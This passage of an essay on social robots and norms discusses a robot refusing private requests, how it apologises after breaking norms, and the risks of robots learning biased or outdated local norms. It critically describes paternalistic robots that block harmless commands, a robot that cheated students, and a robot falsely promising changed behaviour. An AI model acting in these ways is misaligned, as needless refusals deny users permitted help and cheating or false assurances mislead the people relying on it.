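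These findings suggest how the robot could answer Owen. If he asks for the courier's message, it could say, "I'm sorry, I don't read out other people's messages, but I can ask Ruth about the parcel when she's back." If he wants to know what she said about him, it could say, "I won't read those to you. They're private." If he wants the messages to her doctor, it could say, "No. It would be wrong to read them or use them against her." It should probably not mention that the phone is locked, because he might look for the passcode.

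The robot also has to consider whether Owen deserves the reproach. Briggs and colleagues suggest that it use the path model of blame to judge how blameworthy he is for asking, then decide how much of that blame to express. If Ruth has phoned him and asked him to check a message, he has done nothing wrong. A robot that isn't sure should ask or soften its reply. It can also criticize either the action or the person, and "I'd be a bad robot if I did that" threatens Owen's face much less than "You're a bad person for asking."

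### When the robot is the one that broke the norm

Suppose the robot reads one of Ruth's messages aloud in a meeting. It could apologise, explain what happened, justify its decision or promise to do better. Hanson and colleagues cite two experiments on such replies. In Malle and Phillips (2023), robots faced dilemmas in which both acting and not acting could break a norm. Robots that justified their decision by appealing to a norm kept people's trust and received less blame. Correct explanations of what caused the decision did not have this effect. Esterwood and Robert (2021) found that a robot repaired trust better by explaining a failure than by denying it or only apologising.

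The path model can reconcile these seemingly conflicting results about causal explanations. A causal explanation helps show whether the robot could have prevented an accident, but it does not give the robot's reasons for a deliberate act.

If the robot read Ruth's message aloud by accident, it could tell her that it mistook the message for a team announcement. This excuses the robot only if the mistake was hard to avoid. If the robot made the same mistake last week, the explanation will probably backfire by reminding Ruth that somebody should have fixed the problem. If it read the message aloud on purpose because her child's school was urgently trying to reach her, it should give that reason. It might be true that the message exceeded an urgency threshold, but saying so would not tell Ruth why reading it aloud was right. Even a good reason could backfire if the robot could have told her quietly.

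An apology without an explanation leaves Ruth to guess whether it will happen again. A robot can also say "I'm sorry" without admitting anything. Robovie, the robot that cheated students out of a prize, told one of them that it was sorry but never made mistakes like that. A promise to improve deals with the future more directly, and Ruth can check whether the robot keeps it. But if the robot reads out another message, it will have broken both the norm and its promise. A robot that may not remember the conversation tomorrow should not promise to learn from it. If it has reported the problem to the people who maintain it, it would do better to say so. These are predictions from the path model, and researchers would need to test them with robots that break norms more than once.

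### Is it a robot's place to reproach anyone?

Owen might reply that a machine has no business criticising him. Mott and colleagues noted in 2024 that people expect more power over a robot than over a human in the same role, and may want it to leave criticism to humans. Yet participants in both of their studies found the direct refusals fairly appropriate, which is some evidence that people do not automatically think a robot oversteps by objecting. But the participants were acting a part or watching a video, and someone a robot had actually caught snooping might feel differently.

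A robot needs less standing to refuse a request than to reproach the person who made it. Owen isn't entitled to the robot's help in reading Ruth's messages, so it can decline without claiming any authority over him. It needs more authority to lecture him about his character, particularly in front of others, or to report him to a manager. Among online participants in 2026, 16 raised the robot's authority over the human workers, and about 20 asked what data it collected or who would see it.

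Those concerns also weaken the robot's standing, as hypocrisy weakens a person's. A robot that records everyone in the office has little standing to tell Owen to respect Ruth's privacy. But a robot has to observe people to notice violations, and it has to remember past violations to respond more harshly to repeat offenders. Mott and colleagues accept that these abilities may sometimes do more harm than the robot's objections do good. The office robot can avoid much of this problem if it refuses improper requests but doesn't monitor conversations that don't involve it.

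The other complaint is that a robot's politeness is insincere, since it may have no feelings behind the words. People seem to mind this less than one might expect. Participants rated the formal reply the most appropriate of the four, even though it began with an apology and referred to the team as "we". They liked the familiar reply less, perhaps because in it the robot claimed a friendship it did not have. But they rated appropriateness, not sincerity, and an apology for a refusal is only a courtesy, not an admission of wrongdoing.

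When the robot apologises for reading out Ruth's message, she has more reason to care whether it means what it says. Its maintainers can verify a commitment to act differently more easily than anyone can verify regret. The robot could therefore say, "I shouldn't have read that aloud. I no longer read messages aloud in meetings," without claiming to feel terrible. The second sentence is false if nobody has changed the robot's settings, and Ruth may find out at the next meeting.

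## Should robots follow the norms that communities actually have?

A robot that learns an office's norms may refuse to read out a colleague's private messages, but if men in the office routinely talk over women, it could also learn to interrupt women.

Engineers often assume that a robot will behave well if it follows local norms. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) explicitly states the principle that robots should comply with the social, political and legal norms for sharing space. This is plainly right for some norms. Neither side of a corridor is better than the other, but if everybody else keeps right, a robot that keeps left will get in their way.

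In other cases, something can meet the definition of a norm and still be harmful. People in the United States followed and demanded racial segregation, for example. Malle and colleagues say that many past communities died out with "suboptimal systems of norms", though they mention this to show how much norms matter.

A designer cannot assume that a norm is useful because it has survived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that corruption can persist even when it brings a society close to collapse. A bad norm is also harder to change deliberately than a bad law, which a legislature can repeal.

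Two philosophers have listed seven problems with robots that follow norms: bias, paternalism, the tyranny of the majority, pluralistic ignorance, paths of least resistance, outdated norms, and changes that robots themselves cause. They want researchers to stop assuming that the norms are good, not to stop building such robots.

### Whose norms does the robot get?

People often don't realise that their norms are specific to their own group. Suppose a company in western Europe asks its receptionists which norms a reception robot should follow. They may say that visitors should uncover their faces indoors, and most visitors will happily take off a scarf when the robot asks. But a woman who wears a niqab has good reason to object, even if the receptionists meant no insult and simply didn't think of her.

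Societies differ in which everyday behaviours they restrict, as well as in how strict they are overall. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. Participants rated how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as arguing, crying and using a mobile phone, were in 10 situations, such as a funeral or a bus. Societies that put care and liberty ahead of loyalty, authority and purity were more permissive in general, especially about vulgar behaviour, but less permissive about behaviour that has bad consequences for others in a particular situation. An engineer therefore can't adapt a robot to a new country by making all its norms stricter or looser. More than half of the participants were students, and the average age was 27, so the survey may be a poor guide to what residents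 of a care home expect.

A robot with one fixed set of manners favours the group that chose them, but a robot that adapts to each individual stereotypes people if it guesses their norms from their appearance. In *What's appropriate?!*, the philosopher Lena Fiedler imagines a robot in Germany that speaks German to elderly women but assumes that a person of colour speaks English.

The second problem is *paternalism*, which means interfering with people's choices for their own good. It can arise when designers ask experts which norms a robot should uphold, because the experts will choose norms they think benefit people. For example, a robot might ignore any command that contains a swear word. John Stuart Mill argued that people should be free to live as they wish if they don't harm others, and a person who swears at a robot in an empty room harms nobody.

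People may not even mind when the robot itself swears. *Oh F**k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a robot insulted people, cheated or cursed during a card game. The insults and cheating left lasting bad feelings, but participants found the cursing amusing. A hospital robot that told patients, unasked, to diet would be more serious, since patients might feel they had to obey it as they would a doctor. But not every restriction is paternalistic, since a robot that refuses to swear because a child is in the room is protecting somebody else.

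Letting users vote would give the choice back to them, but it creates the third trouble, the *tyranny of the majority*. Suppose 51 of a care home's 100 residents want the robot to enforce silence in the lounge after supper, and 49 want to talk. If the robot enforces the result, it will frustrate almost half the residents every evening. Requiring a larger majority would help in this case, but it would also protect old norms that most people support only because they have never questioned them. Large majorities have also supported norms that were cruel to a minority, and a vote does not account for how much each person has at stake.

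### What if most people privately dislike the norm?

Sometimes most members of a group privately reject a norm but follow it because they wrongly think the others support it. Psychologists call this *pluralistic ignorance*. In a 1972 study cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every landlord interviewed said he would rent to an unmarried couple, but the landlords estimated that only half of other landlords would. Pluralistic ignorance may also help explain why so few fathers in Japan take paternity leave. *I Want to but I Won't* (Miyajima and Yamaguchi, 2017) reports that most male employees would like to take it.

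Suppose that in an office of 100 people, 80 stay at their desks until the manager goes home, but 70 of the 100 privately reject the practice. Only 30 people accept it, so at least 50 of those who stay do so against their own judgement. A robot that learns from behaviour would see 80% compliance and infer a strong norm. It might then schedule meetings for the early evening, or remind a woman putting on her coat that the manager is still in. She would take the reminder as more evidence that her colleagues approve of staying late.

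Robots could also make the norm harder to abandon. Suppose everyone who dislikes it would stop complying if they saw fewer than 75% of the office stay late. If six people started leaving early, compliance would fall to 74% and the norm would collapse. If the office also had 20 robots that always stayed until the manager left, and the staff counted them, 11 people would have to leave early for the norm to collapse. The robots would make no difference if the staff ignored them, but a robot's reminder to the woman with the coat is harder to ignore.

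Whether this office has a norm depends on the definition. If the 70 people who reject the practice never demand it of anyone, the office may not meet the 2019 definition, because only 30 people demand it. But some of the 70 might criticise a colleague for leaving early in order to seem loyal, and a robot could not tell their criticism from sincere criticism. On Bicchieri's account, false beliefs about what other people expect are enough to sustain a norm.

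*What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* reports such misperceptions among 3,653 people in 11 countries, who underestimated how many others held pro-climate views and overestimated how many were sceptical. The errors ranged from at least 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia to 20.8 in Brazil.

A designer who tries to avoid the problem by asking people in private what they really think may still get misleading answers. In *Misperception of peer beliefs reinforces inequitable gender norms among Tanzanian men*, Lawson, Chen and colleagues (2024) interviewed 590 married men about 20 statements on the roles of men and women, and asked them to estimate how many of their peers would agree with each one. Compared with the men's own answers, these estimates exaggerated support for unequal norms on 18 of the statements. The average exaggeration across all 20 was about 19 percentage points.

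Lawson and colleagues also asked 317 of the men's wives what their husbands believed. Measured against the wives' answers, the men exaggerated their peers' support on only 11 statements, and the average error fell to about 6 points. One statement was that a man is justified in hitting his wife if she argues with him. Only 26% of the men said they agreed, but 61% of the wives said their husbands would. The men's median guess about their peers was 50%.

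Wives can also be wrong about their husbands, but Lawson and colleagues argue that the wives are the better source because the men wanted to make a good impression on the interviewer. If so, a designer who trusted the men's answers would conclude that most of them had privately given up a belief they still held. A designer could make the opposite mistake in the office, where staff who fear for their jobs might tell a surveyor that they love staying late.

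The fifth problem arises even when people openly agree that a norm is bad. The sociologist Allan Johnson used *path of least resistance* to describe familiar behavior that people keep to because behaving differently takes effort. For example, employees may sincerely believe in equality but still pay less attention to a female manager. If their company asks them to help design its robots, they may suggest a male voice for a robot that gives instructions and a female voice for one that helps people, without noticing that this conflicts with their beliefs.

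The company could give the first robot a female voice, but some employees might complain about taking orders from it. A robot that treated disapproval as evidence of a prohibition could learn from these complaints that women shouldn't give orders.

### Can a robot keep up with changing norms?

In 2020, people in much of Europe stopped shaking hands within a few weeks because of Covid. A greeting robot that kept offering its hand would have been following an outdated norm that people now considered dangerous.

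It is hard to choose how fast a robot should respond to such changes. Suppose a robot has seen 100 visitors accept a handshake and uses the update rule described earlier, with accepting counted as a yes. If it gives every observation equal weight, it will need about 100 refusals to conclude that handshakes are more likely to be unacceptable than acceptable. If it always gives the latest observation a weight of 0.2, four refusals in a row will be enough. With equal weights, the robot would keep offering its hand well into the pandemic, but with the 0.2 weight it would stop offering handshakes if four visitors in a row refused because they had colds.

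No setting solves this completely, because the first people to abandon a norm look just like people who are breaking it. Twenty years ago, an office worker in jeans might have seemed not to know the dress code, but some of those workers were ahead of a change. A robot that corrected them would have helped preserve the old code.

Eriksson and colleagues compared their results with ratings collected twenty years earlier in 26 of the same societies. Norms had generally become more permissive, but stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. A robot that followed norms from the earlier survey would therefore be too tolerant of such behaviour and too strict about most other things.

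The last of the seven troubles is that robots may change norms. Voice assistants respond best to short commands, and some researchers worry that users will start to speak to people the same way. In a 2019 YouGov survey, more than half of the users questioned said they were rude to their assistants, though this doesn't show that they had become ruder to people.

A hospital robot could change a community's norms even if it followed every norm of good nursing. Patients would have to remember not to ask it for more painkillers, and nurses would have to learn not to leave patients alone with it for too long. People might also come to accept that a machine can provide the company a lonely patient needs. It is plausible that robots will change norms in ways like these, since other technologies have. There is less reason to expect most of the changes to be for the worse.

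### Remedies and their conflicts

Designers could respond in several ways, each of which deals with only some of the troubles.

| Remedy | Troubles it could reduce | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed moral limits that override local norms | Bias, tyranny of the majority | Whoever sets the limits may be biased or paternalistic |
| Asking people what they endorse as well as watching what they do | Pluralistic ignorance, paths of least resistance | People may say whatever makes them look good |
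| Letting each user choose | Paternalism, tyranny of the majority | The choice may harm other people |
| Public deliberation | Bias, paths of least resistance | People with unpopular views may keep quiet |
| Regular revision | Outdated norms, changes caused by robots | The new norm may be worse than the old one |

Some of the five remedies conflict, so using them all together would not avoid these failures. Suppose a care-home resident with a poor memory wants his robot to record all his conversations. Preventing this for his own good would be paternalistic, but his visitors haven't agreed to be recorded. He could have the final say about norms that affect only him, such as whether the robot may swear when they are alone, but very few norms in a shared lounge affect only one person.

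Even the user's consent may mean less than it seems to. A robot can smile, or hesitate before it moves, in a way that leads people to react as though it were alive. In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk (2025) asks whether anyone can inform users well enough about such effects for their consent to count. If the resident enables recording because the robot seems like a friend, he may not be making the choice that the designers meant to offer him.

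Deliberation can conflict with asking people for their honest views. If the office held a public meeting about staying late, the first few speakers might praise the practice to please the manager, and everyone else would leave more convinced that it was popular. An anonymous survey before the meeting would reduce this risk, especially if the company published the results. Lawson and colleagues cite an experiment in Saudi Arabia in which researchers told men that they had overestimated other men's opposition to women working. In a later survey, these men were more likely than a control group to say that their wives had applied and interviewed for jobs.

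Publishing the results could also have unexpected effects. In *Uncovering Pluralistic Ignorance to Change Men’s Communal Self-descriptions, Attitudes, and Behavioral Intentions*, men who received information presenting a traditional norm for men seemed to react against it, becoming less inclined to hide their caring side. It is unclear how long the effects of such information last.

Fixed limits conflict with regular revision, because a community could not vote to change them. They could also impose one group's values on everybody. Fiedler discusses a proposal to build six values into the design of AI: respect for human agency, privacy, fairness, well-being, transparency and accountability. The list omits loyalty, religious purity and respect for elders, which some societies care about a great deal. This is a reason to keep the fixed limits few and narrow. A rule against physically injuring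 people is easier to defend across cultures than a rule about how to weigh family loyalty against personal freedom.

### A robot without norms is no safer

Defenders of norm competence can reply that robots also do harm when they ignore local norms. A companion robot with no bad values could still hurt a patient by answering cheerfully when told of a grave diagnosis, because it doesn't know how people respond to such news. Even a robot built to promote well-being would need to know this.

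The defenders also never proposed blind obedience, since the hybrid approach of Malle and colleagues lets a robot revise the norms it starts with. A robot could question what people teach it, too. In the company that believes in equality, for example, it might notice that people want a male voice for instructions and ask whether they really want that.

This answers the complaint about outdated norms fairly well, and part of the complaint about bias. It does less about harmful norms that are gaining support. If a town becomes more hostile to migrants, a robot that updates its norms accurately will become more hostile too, unless one of its initial norms prevents this. The initial norms are therefore very important, and Malle and colleagues leave it to science to identify them. Surveys and experiments can establish which norms people hold, but showing that a robot should keep a norm the town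 has abandoned requires a moral argument.

Arnold and Scheutz (2023) suggest that robots would also need to grasp the "spirit of a norm", which they argue both rigid rules and learning from data can miss. For example, a care home might have quiet hours so that residents can sleep. A robot that understood this would talk softly to a frightened resident at night instead of telling her to be quiet. Understanding the spirit of a norm helps when a good norm has a bad effect in a particular case, but not when the norm's purpose is itself bad, because a robot that grasped the spirit of segregation would segregate people more thoroughly.

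### Shared practice or principle?

The dispute about robots reflects an older disagreement about whether people should rely on shared practices or on principles they can use to criticise those practices. One argument for relying on practices is that principles are too general to act on. Respect for other people requires some kind of greeting, but it doesn't determine whether to shake hands, as is usual in Britain, or to exchange three kisses, as many Dutch people do. Another argument is that people make plans assuming that others will follow the usual norms. A mistaken principle built into thousands of robots could also do more damage than one town's bad custom.

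A practice isn't justified merely because it is common. People who could appeal only to existing practice would have had no argument against segregation. Fiedler thinks that robots should not blindly follow oppressive norms, and she encourages engineers to build some robots that defy convention. She admits that it is hard to say what makes a norm just.

People can often criticise a community's practices by appealing to values the community already holds. The company that ignores its female managers says that it values equality, so its employees can criticise the practice on those grounds. A robot could reasonably point out the inconsistency without claiming special moral insight. This kind of criticism isn't possible where a community's values support the harmful practice, as when most people in a town sincerely believe that women should obey men. The designer then has to appeal to a principle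 that the town rejects, and should be open about doing so.

One compromise is to separate the two halves of the definition of a norm, so that a robot follows a norm without demanding that anyone else follow it. The office robot could go on working until the manager left and say nothing to the woman with the coat. That would avoid most of the paternalism and give her less reason to misjudge what her colleagues think. Designers could require stronger evidence before a robot demands something than before it complies. They should also distinguish demands that protect someone, such as telling a visitor not to read a patient's chart, from demands that only enforce conformity.

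Some norms are so harmful that a robot should not follow them, even quietly. If the waiters in a restaurant always serve white customers first, a robot waiter should not copy them, however many people expect it to. The robot could break the local norm by serving customers in the order they arrived, and it would not need to lecture anyone.

### Who should decide?

At present, the people who build robots have much of the say over which norms the robots follow. Tanqueray and Larsson (2023), in *What Norms Are Social Robots Reflecting*, argue that researchers should pay attention to who shapes the technology, not just to how it works. They studied developers of social robots, who are mostly engineers, by observing a conference and conducting interviews. Engineers' knowledge of what a robot can do gives them no special authority over how a care home's residents should live.

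A fairer arrangement would give authority over each norm to the people it affects. Residents could decide how the robot behaves in their own rooms, and residents and staff could decide together about the lounge. Neither group should be able to permit abuse or discrimination, so those limits belong in law, where courts can enforce them and voters can eventually change them.

Public places are harder because they have no fixed membership. Fiedler describes a park in Berlin where elderly women chat on one bench while teenagers drink and play loud music on another, and a cleaning robot would have to get along with both groups. A vote held in the park would leave out people who come next week, so the city would probably have to set the rules. Existing law offers little guidance on manners. According to Fiedler, German rules allow mobile robots in traffic to make sounds only as warnings, so a robot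 on the street may not greet people without a special permit.
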